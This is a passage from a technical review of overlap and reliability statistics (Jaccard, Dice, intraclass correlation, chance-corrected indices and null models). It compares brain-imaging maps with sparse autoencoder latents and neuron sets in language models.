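Stevens and colleagues suggest that this averaging explains why two earlier studies disagreed. Rombouts and colleagues found a peak in their group's overlap, while a later study found only a steady decline. The Rombouts study used a normalised measure of activity, which may have brought different people's peaks closer together.

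Stevens and colleagues also propose using the peaks to choose each person's threshold. This may be a good way to find the voxels that respond most reliably. But choosing the threshold that maximises overlap biases the measured overlap upward, as does matching latents and scoring them on the same text. An unbiased estimate would need a third scan.

Using a different threshold for each map does not always increase their overlap much. *Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Language Preoperative Planning* compares language maps made from the same people at rest and during a task. The best thresholds were 2 for the resting maps and 3.25 for the task maps, but they raised the average Dice coefficient only from 0.248 to 0.256, which was not a statistically significant increase.

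Soltysik (2020), in *Optimizing data processing to improve the reproducibility of single‐subject functional magnetic resonance*, reviews other conflicting results. Three studies of language tasks found more overlap at lower thresholds. A fourth found the same for naming pictures and producing antonyms, but found that the threshold had no effect when participants produced verbs.

Soltysik then reanalysed two sessions from each of ten people in 400 ways, using every combination of four head-motion corrections, five levels of spatial smoothing, five regression methods and four thresholding methods. Heavy smoothing, which blends each voxel's signal with those of its neighbours, raised the Dice coefficient, but the active area's volume and centre position were most reproducible with little or no smoothing. This shows that a processing step can raise overlap while making the location of the activity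 less reproducible. Soltysik's broader conclusion, that overlap may be unsuitable for testing the reproducibility of fMRI, seems too sweeping.

Holiga and colleagues varied the threshold for group maps of all eight tasks. For seven of them, J between the two visits was highest at a t-value of almost exactly 0. These maximum values ranged from 0.43 for a task that required withholding a response to 0.90 for the task with monetary rewards. They infer that the overall pattern of activation and deactivation is reproducible even though most of the brain does not reach significance. For most tasks, J fell considerably at high thresholds, so the strongest responses overlapped less.

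The high scores at a threshold of 0 are partly due to the size of the sets. If half the voxels in each map are above 0, unrelated maps have a J of 1/3, and J is higher if more than half are. Set size cannot explain the result for the remaining task, matching pictures of faces. Its J peaked at 0.81 at a t-value of 5.61, as one would expect if a group of voxels were much more active than the rest.

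### When a difference map has almost no overlap

*Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) uses a threshold of p < 0.01. In its clinical sample of recently detoxified alcohol-dependent patients and controls, J across three weeks was 0.35 when learned cues conflicted with the required action and 0.29 when they matched it. These figures are close to the developmental sample's overlap of about a third after three years. Between random halves of a single session's trials, J was about 0.5 for either condition. J for the difference between the conditions was at most 0.004, both within a session and across sessions.

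The threshold does not explain this result. The study also calculated intraclass correlations, which use the size of the signal and need no threshold, to test whether people with a relatively strong signal in one session also had one in the next. Across sessions in the four brain regions tested, these correlations were between −0.14 and 0.01 for the difference between conditions, and between 0.13 and 0.51 for the conditions taken separately.

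The two conditions produce highly correlated signals, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share and leaves mainly noise. If both conditions have the same variance and a reliability of r, and they correlate with each other at c, the standard formula for the reliability of their difference is

(r − c) / (1 − c).

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the difference has a reliability of only 0.2. If c rises to 0.6, it has none.

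Interpretability researchers also select units by differences in activation, for example between two versions of a prompt. A fixed network adds no measurement noise, but variation between training runs can have the same effect. Two runs may produce similar activations for each prompt, even though the small difference between the prompts' activations is not the same in both runs.

### Neurons from the top 0.05% to the top 5%

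*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* repeats the comparison with four percentages, which makes it a useful test of the threshold, although it compares tasks within a model rather than seeds or checkpoints. Its 46 tasks belong to four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The table gives the average J across six models.

| Neurons kept for each task | J, same domain | J, different domains | Ratio |
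|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.128 | 0.024 | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.129 | 0.030 | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 0.098 | 0.047 | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 0.141 | 0.102 | 1.4 |

Tasks in the same domain share more of their important neurons than tasks in different domains at every threshold, so the main conclusion, like Maitra's list of outlying sessions, does not depend on the threshold chosen. The difference was significant at each threshold (p < 0.0001) in a test that shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times. But its size depends heavily on the threshold. A reader who saw only the top 0.05% would conclude that the domains use almost separate neurons, while the top 5% suggests considerable sharing.

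The effect of the threshold shows only when J for tasks in the same domain is compared with J for tasks from different domains. Same-domain J alone is nearly the same at the two extreme thresholds (0.128 and 0.141) and is lowest in between.

The study attributes the shrinking ratio to weaker, less specialised neurons that enter the sets as the threshold loosens. It adds that some shrinkage is inevitable because large sets drawn from the same pool must overlap. This effect is probably small here. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would have a J of only about 0.026, so most of the 0.102 overlap between domains must come from something else, such as neurons that many tasks use.

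### Latents just below the cut

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* measures how easily a TopK SAE's active set changes. It takes SAEs from two successive layers of a small language model, sets one active latent at the earlier layer to zero, and checks which latents are active at the later layer. In five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing the latent changed the later active set in 74–89% of cases, and reducing it by a tenth changed the set in 19–25%.

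In most of these SAEs, 16 latents are active on each token. If one of them is replaced by another, the old and new sets share 15 of 17 latents, and J falls from 1 to 0.88. Four such replacements reduce it to 0.60.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also measures how much each swap alters the latents' activations. When a latent enters a TopK set, its activation jumps from 0 to roughly the cut-off. When the active set changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. In a comparable pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing one latent made at least one other cross zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change. J on non-zero activations would register a different active set in both kinds of SAE, even though the crossings contributed little to the overall change in the ReLU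 pair.

The study then tested whether near misses make seeds appear more different than they are. It trained pairs of TopK SAEs from six seeds, each with 16,384 latents and at most 32 active on a token. For each seed it built an attribution graph, a table of how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at the next. It tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's by writing each latent of the first seed as a combination of a few latents of the second.

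The reconstruction scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect, when it could use all the second seed's latents, and 0.47 when it could use only those active on the same token. Adding back the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Much of what seemed to be missing from the second seed was therefore present just below its cut-off.

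These scores come from one small model and measure agreement between graphs rather than J, but they suggest a check for anyone who finds a low J between TopK SAEs. The researcher can save the encoder scores before the SAE discards the smaller ones, then count how many of the 32 latents active in one run have counterparts among the top 64 in the other. If most do, latents that just missed the cutoff account for much of the disagreement, but if few do, changing the threshold slightly won't help.

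### Correlating the raw values

The most direct way to avoid a threshold is to correlate the values themselves across all matched units. A latent that changes from 3.11 to 3.09 then has almost no effect on the result.

*Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* (2019) shows how far correlation and overlap can diverge. It reanalysed the raw data from three published brain-imaging studies with the three main software packages, AFNI, FSL and SPM. Because the scans were identical, any disagreement came from the analysis. Five of the fourteen analyses contained errors, which Bowring, Maumet and Nichols corrected in *Erratum* (2020). After the correction, Dice coefficients between packages ranged from 0 to 0.769 and correlations from 0.429 to 0.870. The lowest correlation may be out of date, because in the original paper it came from an FSL analysis that was later redone.

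The errors did not affect the comparison of packages for one of the studies, in which people inflated a virtual balloon for rewards at the risk of bursting it. Correlations between the packages' maps ranged from 0.61 to 0.68, but the average Dice coefficient for the sets of significant voxels was only 0.379, or a J of about 0.23. The maps agreed moderately well overall, but the sets shared less than a quarter of their combined voxels.

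The Dice coefficient of 0 comes from a study of how people reason about false beliefs. After the correction, AFNI was the only package to find significant deactivation. An empty set cannot overlap with anything, so the score is 0 however similar the maps are below the threshold. If neither package had found any, J would have been 0/0, which is undefined.

The same thing happened within a single package, FSL. For the balloon study, its standard significance test and its permutation test, which estimates significance by repeatedly rearranging the data, produced maps with a correlation of 0.844. But the permutation test found no significant activation, so the Dice coefficient between the two sets was 0.

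A correlation can't be used to predict how J will vary with the threshold unless the distribution of values is known. *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI* compares two methods of finding active voxels in the same scans. For one task, the two methods' maps had a correlation of 0.69. Their Dice coefficients at three thresholds were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.56, which correspond to J values of about 0.61, 0.49 and 0.39. For another task, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.75, but the Dice coefficients were 0.77, 0.81 and 0.77.

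Correlation can also miss important disagreements. In the example of four latents with activations of 1 to 4 in run A and 3 to 6 in run B, the correlation is 1 even though every latent is stronger in run B. Two maps can also be highly correlated but disagree about the strongest units, as with the maps that had a correlation of 0.8 but shared only 38% of their top 1%. That disagreement matters to a surgeon planning around the strongest voxels or a researcher publishing a list of top latents.

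In sparse data, a few large values can dominate the correlation. Suppose two runs have 10,000 matched latents and both activate one of them at 100. Each run also activates 50 others at 1, and the runs have none of these in common. The correlation is 0.995 because the shared strong latent dominates it, but J on non-zero activations is 1/101, or about 0.01, because it gives each of the hundred weak latents the same weight as the strong one.

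### Intraclass correlation

An intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in a set of repeated measurements comes from lasting differences between the things measured. In its simplest form,

ICC = variance between things / (variance between things + error variance).

Some versions also count a general shift between sessions as error. In the four-latent example, every value rises by 2 from run A to run B, so a version that requires absolute agreement gives 0.45, while one that requires only consistency gives 1, like the ordinary correlation.

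Jaeger, Marchal-Crespo and colleagues (2015), in *Test-retest reliability of fMRI experiments during robot-assisted active and passive stepping*, consider the ICC the most appropriate measure of reliability for fMRI because it is calculated from the variance of the data and does not depend on the magnitude of the activations. They scanned 16 healthy people in two sessions six weeks apart, while the participants either actively made stepping movements or had their legs moved by a robot. Eight people were excluded because they moved their heads too much. For the rest, ICCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 for active stepping and from 0.48 to 0.72 for passive stepping. The regional overlap between sessions was also higher for active stepping, so activity was more reproducible in that task by both measures.

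An ICC means little unless the reader knows what it compares. An ICC across the voxels in a map measures whether the same places respond strongly each time, whereas an ICC across people measures whether those with the strongest response in one session also have it in the next.

In a memory task, Holiga and colleagues found an ICC of 0.97 between the two visits' group maps, and J was as high as 0.87. But when they compared people at each activated voxel, the median ICC was 0.44, and for each person's average signal across the activated regions, it was −0.21. The task activated largely the same places on both visits, but the people with the strongest average response on the first visit did not reliably have the strongest on the second.

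The same choice arises when comparing neural networks. An ICC across latents on one input shows whether the same latents are strongly active in both runs, much like J between the sets of active units. An ICC across inputs for one matched pair of latents shows whether both respond strongly to the same text, much like J between the sets of inputs on which they fire.

The ICC also depends on how much the measured items differ from one another. If the error variance is 1, raising the variance between people from 1 to 9 raises the ICC from 0.5 to 0.9. A usable measurement can therefore have a low ICC in a group of similar people. Likewise, a latent that responds almost equally to every sampled text can have a low ICC between runs.

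### Weighted Jaccard and a curve over all thresholds

The Jaccard index itself has a version that uses raw values. If matched units have activations xᵢ in one run and yᵢ in the other, and none are negative, the weighted Jaccard index is

J_w = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ).

J_w equals the ordinary J when every activation is either 0 or 1. For the four latents above, the smaller values add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and the larger ones to 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18, so J_w is 10/18, or 0.56. For the two runs that share one latent at 100 and each have 50 other latents of their own at 1, J_w is 100/200, or 0.50, which is between the J of 0.01 and the correlation of 0.995.

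The weighted index J_w is an average of J over all thresholds, with more weight on those where the union is larger. At a threshold t, a unit belongs to the intersection if the smaller of its two activations exceeds t, and to the union if the larger one does. Adding up the sizes of the intersections as t rises from 0 gives the sum of the smaller activations, and doing the same for the unions gives the sum of the larger ones. In the four-latent example, J is 1 for thresholds below 1, 3/4 from 1, 2/4 from 2, 1/3 from 3, and 0 from 4 until the threshold reaches 6, where the union is empty. The intersections add up to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the unions to 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 18, so J_w is 10/18.

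This index is sensitive to scale. If run B has the same pattern as run A but every activation is twice as large, J_w is 0.5. Researchers can divide each run's activations by their total first, but that removes any real difference in overall strength. Test statistics in brain maps can be negative, so activation and deactivation would also need separate treatment. If the values come from a TopK SAE after its selection step, a latent just below the cut-off is still recorded as 0. The cut-off therefore still affects J_w, but less than it affects J, because the latents near it have small activations.

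Plotting J against the threshold keeps the information that J_w loses by averaging. If the threshold is set as a percentage of units kept instead of a fixed activation value, the plot doesn't depend on the overall scale of each run. The curve would show whether agreement is concentrated in the strongest units, as in the face-matching task, or spread through the map, and whether a published score came from an unusually favourable threshold.

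A curve is harder to summarise than a single score. The area under it depends on the axis scale. The range from 0.1% to 10% takes up about a tenth of a linear axis running from 0.1% to 100%, but two-thirds of a logarithmic one. Averaging curves over people or inputs can erase peaks, as it did for the finger-tapping volunteers. Every curve also reaches 1 when all the units are kept, even if the runs have nothing in common, so it needs a second curve showing chance overlap at each threshold.

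## Comparing the score with chance when the sets are sparse

Two unrelated runs will sometimes activate the same unit by chance. Chance overlap is the average J between unrelated runs, and it depends on how many units each run activates and how many units are available.

Suppose run A has a active units and run B has b, out of N matched units, and every selection of those sizes is equally likely. Any unit in A's set then has a probability of b/N of being in B's set too, so the number of shared units, X, averages ab/N. X follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the number of aces in a dealt hand of cards:

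P(X = x) = C(a, x) × C(N − a, b − x) / C(N, b),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Since J = X / (a + b − X), putting in the average value of X gives the chance overlap E:

E ≈ (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N).

If both sets have k units, this simplifies to

E ≈ k / (2N − k).

Petković, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzzy Jaccard Index*, recommend the second formula as an accurate approximation for comparing the top k items of two ranked lists. The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, show that the formula is exact if the set sizes can vary. In their model, each item independently has probability p of being in the first set and q of being in the second. An item in the union is then in both sets with probability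 pq / (p + q − pq), however large the union is, so this is also the average J.

### What 64 random latents out of 16,384 share

In the earlier example of an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active on each token, chance overlap was about 0.002. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible score:

| Shared latents | J | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.008 | 20% |
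| 2 | 0.016 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.2% |
| 4 or more | 0.032 or more | 0.01% |

On any one token, J is either 0 or at least 0.008, which is four times the chance level. A score of four times chance on a single token therefore means only that the runs share one latent, which unrelated runs would also do on about a fifth of tokens.

Chance overlap is much higher when the sets take up more of the pool. Two random sets of 20 items from 512 have an average J of 0.020, a figure Han and Kim (2026) give in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* for methods that each pick the 20 most important positions in a stretch of DNA. A score of 0.5 has no special meaning, since chance is 0.33 for sets containing half the units and 0.002 for the SAE. Han and Kim observe that readers sometimes treat 0.5 as the natural midpoint of such agreement scores.

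### Ratios to chance and the adjusted index

Maitra's hypothetical pair of brain maps had a J of only 0.081. The maps had 3,604 and 10,813 active voxels out of 360,448. Random maps of these sizes would share about 108 active voxels, but the pair shared 1,081. Chance J for these sizes is 0.0076, so the pair's score is almost 11 times chance.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it is a poor way to compare results at different thresholds. Its maximum is 1/E, which is 3 when each set contains half the units and about 2,000 when each contains 0.1% of them. The alternative is the adjusted index,

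J_adj = (J − E) / (1 − E),

which is 0 at chance, 1 when the sets are identical and negative below chance. For the two maps with a correlation of 0.8, the ratio and the adjusted index move in opposite directions:

| Units kept in each map | J | Chance J | J divided by chance | Adjusted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.66 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| Top 10% | 0.39 | 0.053 | 7.4 | 0.36 |
| Top 1% | 0.23 | 0.0050 | 46 | 0.23 |
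| Top 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 300 | 0.15 |

The strongest units appear the most reproducible in the fourth column and the least reproducible in the fifth. The correlation between the maps is 0.8 in every row, so neither correction removes the effect of the threshold. The adjusted index also hardly differs from J when the sets are sparse. It is mainly useful for small pools, or for sets whose sizes vary a lot between comparisons.

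Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, had ten language models choose, from lists of two to twenty Spanish words, those that people in a given country use for some object or idea, and compared each choice with an expert's list. Scores correlated significantly with the chance baseline for eight of the ten models under the plain Jaccard index, but for only three under the adjusted index. The plain score therefore partly measured how easy the sets were to match by guessing.

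Kawasaki also set negative adjusted scores to zero, which seems a mistake if the scores are to be averaged. Suppose a list has eight words, two of them correct, and a guesser picks two at random. J is 0 in 54% of cases, 1/3 in 43% and 1 in the remaining 4%, for an average of 0.18. The approximate formula gives 0.14, a larger error than in the SAE example because the pool is so small. If E is 0.14, the guesser's adjusted scores average 0.04 when negative values are kept and 0.13 when they are set to zero. The study's baseline, which picks the first few words of a shuffled list, scored 0.137, although the index is supposed to give 0 for guessing. Setting negative scores to zero probably accounts for most of the difference. Researchers should keep the small negative scores in a sparse SAE for the same reason, since unrelated sets there share nothing on most tokens.

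### P-values for small counts

The hypergeometric p-value is the probability that random sets of the same sizes would share at least as many units as the observed sets do. For the SAE, it is 0.22 for one shared latent, 0.026 for two and 0.002 for three. If the runs share 16 of their 64 latents, J is only 0.14, but the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰.

A permutation test estimates the same probability by simulation. The researcher randomly reassigns the units of run B to the units of run A, recalculates J and repeats this many times. If S shuffles out of R give a J at least as high as the observed one, the p-value is (S + 1)/(R + 1), so it can't fall below 0.001 with 999 shuffles. The test is useful when the researcher restricts the shuffle, for instance to units in the same layer. When every reassignment is allowed, it is a slower way of estimating the hypergeometric probability.

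Chung and colleagues offer several other methods, developed for ecologists comparing where two species occur. They found that earlier p-values based on the hypergeometric distribution were inaccurate for such data, where the number of places a species occupies is random. This matters less for a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents. One of their methods, a normal approximation for large samples, would work badly for such sparse sets. For 64 latents out of 16,384, it gives J a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.004, which puts about 31% of the probability below zero, although J cannot be negative. Exact counts or resampling are safer when the expected number of shared units is below one.

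### Two empty sets

If no unit passes the threshold in either run, J is 0/0 and the researcher has to choose a value for it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) compares the neurons that different inputs activate in small networks and sets J to 1 when both sets are empty. Chung and colleagues instead set J to its chance value, which makes the adjusted index 0.

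The value assigned to empty pairs can change the conclusion. Suppose 30% of inputs activate nothing in either run, and J averages 0.20 on the others. The overall average is 0.44 if empty pairs count as 1, and 0.14 if they count as 0. With the first convention, a researcher can also increase the score by raising the threshold until more inputs activate nothing in either run.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* measured how consistently a selection method picked the same neurons from different samples of text. With 500 texts and the study's usual settings, the method picked no neurons, yet the stability score was a perfect 1.0. The study marked these results as degenerate and used a larger sample. Two runs that select nothing agree that no unit passed the threshold, but they provide no evidence about which units recur. The clearest practice is to leave pairs of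 empty sets out of the average and report how many there were.

### Above chance and high enough to matter

With enough data, even a trivial overlap becomes statistically significant. If the SAE comparison covers 10,000 independent tokens, an average J of 0.003 is about 26 standard errors above chance, yet the runs share fewer than 0.4 of their 64 latents per token on average. The p-value shows only that the runs are not completely unrelated, which most people would already expect of two networks trained on the same text.

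Judging whether an overlap is large takes a second reference point besides chance, such as the score the same method reaches when it should find the same thing twice. The BERT neuron study has both. For each of six AI text generators, it found between 45 and 62 of BERT's 9,216 neurons that consistently helped a simple classifier detect that generator's text. J averaged 0.073 over the 15 pairs of generators, about 24 times the chance value of 0.003. When the study repeated the selection for one generator on different portions of the data, J averaged between 0.67 and 0.76. The overlap between generators is therefore far above chance, but only about a tenth of the overlap between repeated selections for the same generator.

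The average also doesn't show the difference between generators with extra training to follow instructions and those without it. J ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 among the four with this training and was 0.12 between the two without it, GPT-2 and MPT. The eight mixed pairs averaged only 0.015.

Counts are more informative than ratios for these mixed pairs. The study lists MPT and Mistral at four times chance, but they share only one neuron, and random sets of the same sizes would share at least one 22% of the time. Three mixed pairs share none, but random sets would also share none about 70% of the time, so this isn't evidence that the generators' sets overlap less than chance.

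Adding the pairs together gives a clearer answer. Across its four mixed pairs, GPT-2 shares 11 neurons with the other sets, compared with 1.4 expected by chance. MPT shares 2, compared with 1.2 expected by chance. GPT-2's set therefore overlaps with those of the instruction-trained generators more than chance would explain, while MPT's overlap is close to chance.

### The best match out of thousands

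The calculations so far assume that the researcher chose the pair of sets before looking at their overlap. Searching for the best match inflates the score, so the null distribution for a best match is that of the highest score among all the candidates.

If an SAE has 4,096 latents, with 64 active on each token, an average latent fires on about 78 tokens in a sample of 5,000 (5,000 × 64/4,096). Two random sets of 78 tokens from that sample share about 1.2 tokens on average (78²/5,000). The probability that a given pair shares at least seven is about 0.0002, so an overlap that large would look like strong evidence if the researcher had chosen the pair in advance.

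But a search through 4,096 candidates gives this rare event 4,096 chances to happen. If p is the probability for one candidate and M is the number of independent candidates, the probability that at least one does as well is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

Here the best random match has a 53% chance of sharing at least seven tokens, so it typically shares about seven, for a J of 7/149, or 0.047. If the researcher repeated the search for all 4,096 latents of the first run, more than 2,000 would have a match that good by accident.

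The formula is only a guide because real latents are not independent of one another. A permutation test accounts for this dependence. The researcher shuffles the texts of one run relative to the other, repeats the whole search, including any one-to-one assignment, and compares the observed best score with the best scores from the shuffled data.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used a sample and dictionary of this size. It introduces SAEs whose decoder directions each have only d non-zero entries, rather than the 512 of an ordinary SAE for the same model, and tests whether they learn different features. A feature counts as "novel" if its best J with any feature of an ordinary SAE is below 0.1. With d = 7, 85% of features were novel in one seed, and with d = 200, 60% were.

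The study compared these figures with those for random firing sets of the same sizes as the real ones. Of the random sets, 97% counted as novel at d = 7 and 100% at d = 200. The real features therefore matched the ordinary SAE more often than chance would explain, even though most failed the test.

It also concluded that rarity had inflated the number of novel features, because J between small random sets is almost always below 0.1. The firing rates support this. The median novel feature fired on 0.8% to 1.0% of the 128,000 tokens, depending on d, while the median feature with a best J above 0.5 fired on at least 2.5%. Only 22 of 4,096 features had a best J above 0.5 at d = 7, and 57 did at d = 200.

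The cut-off of 0.1 is higher than needed to rule out chance matches. To reach it, a latent that fires on 78 tokens must share 15 of them with an equally active partner, about twice as many as the best random match would share. A latent that shares 12 has a J of 0.083 and counts as novel, although a random search would find a match that good less than once in 100,000 attempts. A "novel" latent in this study can therefore have any degree of overlap below the cut-off, including overlap well above chance.

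Besides random sets, another useful comparison was two ordinary SAEs with different seeds, for which the figure was 68%. By that standard, the 85% at d = 7 suggests an unusual set of features, but the figure was also 68% at d = 50 and only 60% at d = 200. Comparing the scores only with chance would not show that a new seed produces most of this novelty without any change of design.

### When some units are more likely to be active

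Under the uniform null, every unit is equally likely to be active. Real latents differ greatly in how often they fire, so two unrelated tokens will often share the common ones.

Let pᵢ be the fraction of tokens on which unit i is active in run A, and qᵢ the fraction for its counterpart in run B. On two unrelated tokens, both are active with probability pᵢqᵢ, so the expected number of shared units is

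Σ pᵢqᵢ.

If all the rates are equal, the sum is ab/N, as before. If the rates are uneven but the same in both runs, the sum is larger than ab/N by N times the variance of the rates.

For example, suppose 320 of the 16,384 latents each fire on 10% of tokens. They supply 32 of the 64 active latents on an average token, and the remaining 16,064 latents supply the other 32. Two unrelated tokens then share about 3.2 frequent latents and 0.06 rare ones on average, so J is about 0.026. That is 13 times the uniform chance level, but it gives no information about the content of either token. Latents that are active on nearly every token raise the chance level further.

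A simple rate-matched null compares run A's active set on one token with run B's active set on a token from a different document. This preserves each latent's firing rate and any tendency of latents within a run to fire together. If J is 0.14 on the same tokens and 0.026 on mismatched ones, the difference reflects agreement about the particular input. The overlap that the null removes may still matter, since two runs that learn the same common latents have reproduced something. But a claim that the same latents respond to a particular sentence needs a score above the mismatched one.

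Location can matter as well as firing rate. In the BERT neuron study, the instruction-trained generators had 30–36% of their selected neurons in the last of BERT's twelve layers, which contains a twelfth of the neurons. Two such sets will overlap more than the uniform null predicts even if the choice within each layer is random. The sets for Cohere and Mistral have 62 and 45 neurons, of which 19 and 16 are in the last layer. The uniform null predicts 0.30 shared neurons. A stricter null, which fixes how many neurons each set has in the last layer, the layer before it and the other ten layers combined, predicts 0.54. The two sets share 21 neurons, so their J is 86 times chance under the uniform null and about 48 times chance under the stricter one, which is still far above chance.

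Comparing each layer with its own baseline can also show in which layers the sets agree. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) selected the parameters most important for solving mathematical problems in English, German, French and Hindi. J between languages was well above a random baseline in the middle layers but not in the first and last few, a difference that a single score for the whole model would have hidden.

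### A measured case from DNA models

Han and Kim measured how much the choice of null matters in genomics. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at short characteristic sequences called motifs. Researchers train a network to recognise stretches of DNA where a factor attaches, then use an attribution method to find which positions influenced the network most. The score is the fraction of the known motif that lies inside the window of the same length with the highest attribution. This overlap measure differs from J but has the same problem with chance.

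If a motif of length L is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of N positions, the chance score is L/(N − L + 1). For 268 transcription factors and stretches of 512 positions, this score ranged from 0.012 to 0.043 because the motifs differed in length. But the data set had centred each stretch on a binding site, so the motifs were concentrated near the middle. Allowing for this raised the chance score for the transcription factor CTCF from 0.0385 to 0.0697. For the five factors that Han and Kim studied in detail, the score rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.

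They conclude that correcting for chance overturns an earlier study's division of the five factors into two successes, one partial failure and two complete failures. Their own measurements only partly support this. GATA1, which the earlier study classed as the partial failure, already had the second-highest score before the correction (0.502) and stayed second after it (0.479), so its standing changed mainly because of the new measurements rather than the correction.

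The choice of null matters more for the two complete failures, SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim read the earlier study's scores off a published graph and found that they were 1.4 and 1.5 times the uniform chance level, but 0.7 and 0.8 times chance after allowing for the motifs' position. The results can therefore look like weak successes or no success, depending on the null.

### Smooth maps and neighbouring tokens

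Active voxels in a brain map come in clumps, because neighbouring parts of the brain respond together and because analysts often smooth the data. Unlike uneven rates, clumping leaves the average chance overlap about the same but makes individual chance overlaps vary much more.

In Maitra's example, if all the voxels were independent, the number shared by chance would average 108, with a standard deviation of about 10. An overlap of 216 voxels would be more than 10 standard deviations above that average. If the voxels instead switch on and off in blocks of 100, the maps contain about 36 and 108 active blocks out of 3,604. They still share 108 voxels on average, or 1.08 blocks, but two random maps would share at least two blocks, or 200 voxels, about 29% of the time, so an overlap of roughly that size would no longer be unusual.

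Han and Kim use the uniform null only to set the zero point of their adjusted score, and use shuffled sequences to test significance. They cite an argument that changing the null model changes a statistic's spread but has little effect on its average. The block example shows that this holds for clumping, but their own CTCF result shows that it fails when some positions are more likely than others to be in a set, because uneven rates can shift the zero point.

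A structured null keeps these properties of the data and removes only the link between the two sets. For firing sets, the researcher can shuffle whole documents instead of single tokens, because a latent that responds to legal language will fire many times in one contract and rarely elsewhere. For brain maps, the null maps need the same smoothness and number of active voxels as the real ones.

*Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies* thresholds its null maps at the same proportion as the real maps, so both keep the same number of voxels. It also counts a voxel as shared only if it has the same sign in both maps, so a voxel that is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other adds to the union but not to the intersection. If the two signs are equally common, this rule roughly halves the chance overlap, and a null that ignored sign would overestimate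 it.

Even a well-built null describes only the pair of runs being compared. Han and Kim retrained their networks to see how much the adjusted score changed. With three seeds, GATA1 appeared the most stable of the five factors, with scores that differed by only 0.009. Two more seeds gave scores that were lower by about 0.17 or more, although the networks recognised binding sites almost equally well. For CTCF, the margin of error calculated within one run was 0.019, but the standard deviation across five runs was 0.066. A comparison of two seeds can therefore have a tiny p-value against chance and still poorly predict the score that a third seed would give.

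## When low overlap hides shared structure

A J close to chance shows that the matched latents of two runs rarely fire together. The SAEs may still represent the same things, because one may use several latents for what the other represents with one. Comparing single latents counts most of that as disagreement. The mismatch can arise when a latent splits, a specific latent absorbs part of a general one, or the two SAEs use different directions to describe the same region of activation space.

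### Splitting

Suppose a latent in run A fires on 1,000 tokens, and run B divides those tokens among four latents that fire on 250 each. Each of the four has a J of 250/1,000, or 0.25, with run A's latent, but the union of their firing sets has a J of 1. A one-to-one matching can pair run A's latent with only one of the four, so the other three, which fire on the remaining 750 tokens, have no proper counterpart.

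Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a known case in which a small SAE had one latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Their own work also shows that larger dictionaries can combine features. If a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the combinations are equally common, "blue" and "blue square" have a J of 1/3, and the union of the three blue latents recovers "blue" exactly. But "blue square" also belongs to the union for "square", so the nine latents can't be split into six separate groups, one for each original latent.

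These examples compare dictionaries of different sizes, but low overlap can also hide shared structure between networks of the same size. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) suggested that one image classifier might use six units to span a subspace for faces where another uses five. A one-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

It may be uncommon for one SAE seed to split another seed's latent into several with roughly the same direction. Gerasimov and colleagues identified almost the same recurring latents whether they let several latents share a match or required one-to-one pairs (J = 0.978 between the two lists). If such splits were common, the pieces would share a match and the one-to-one rule would drop all but one of them, making the lists differ more. This comparison would miss pieces whose directions differ more from the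 original latent's.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent also represents the general feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope SAE. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The "starts with S" component of latent 1085's decoder direction is about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on that token, so it contributes a similar amount.

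Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the language model uses this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent first, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Sparsity training encourages this arrangement. If a general and a specific latent have perpendicular directions and both fire at strength 1, their total activation is 2. One latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector at strength √2, about 1.41, which lowers a penalty on total activation. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small SAE by making one artificial feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly.

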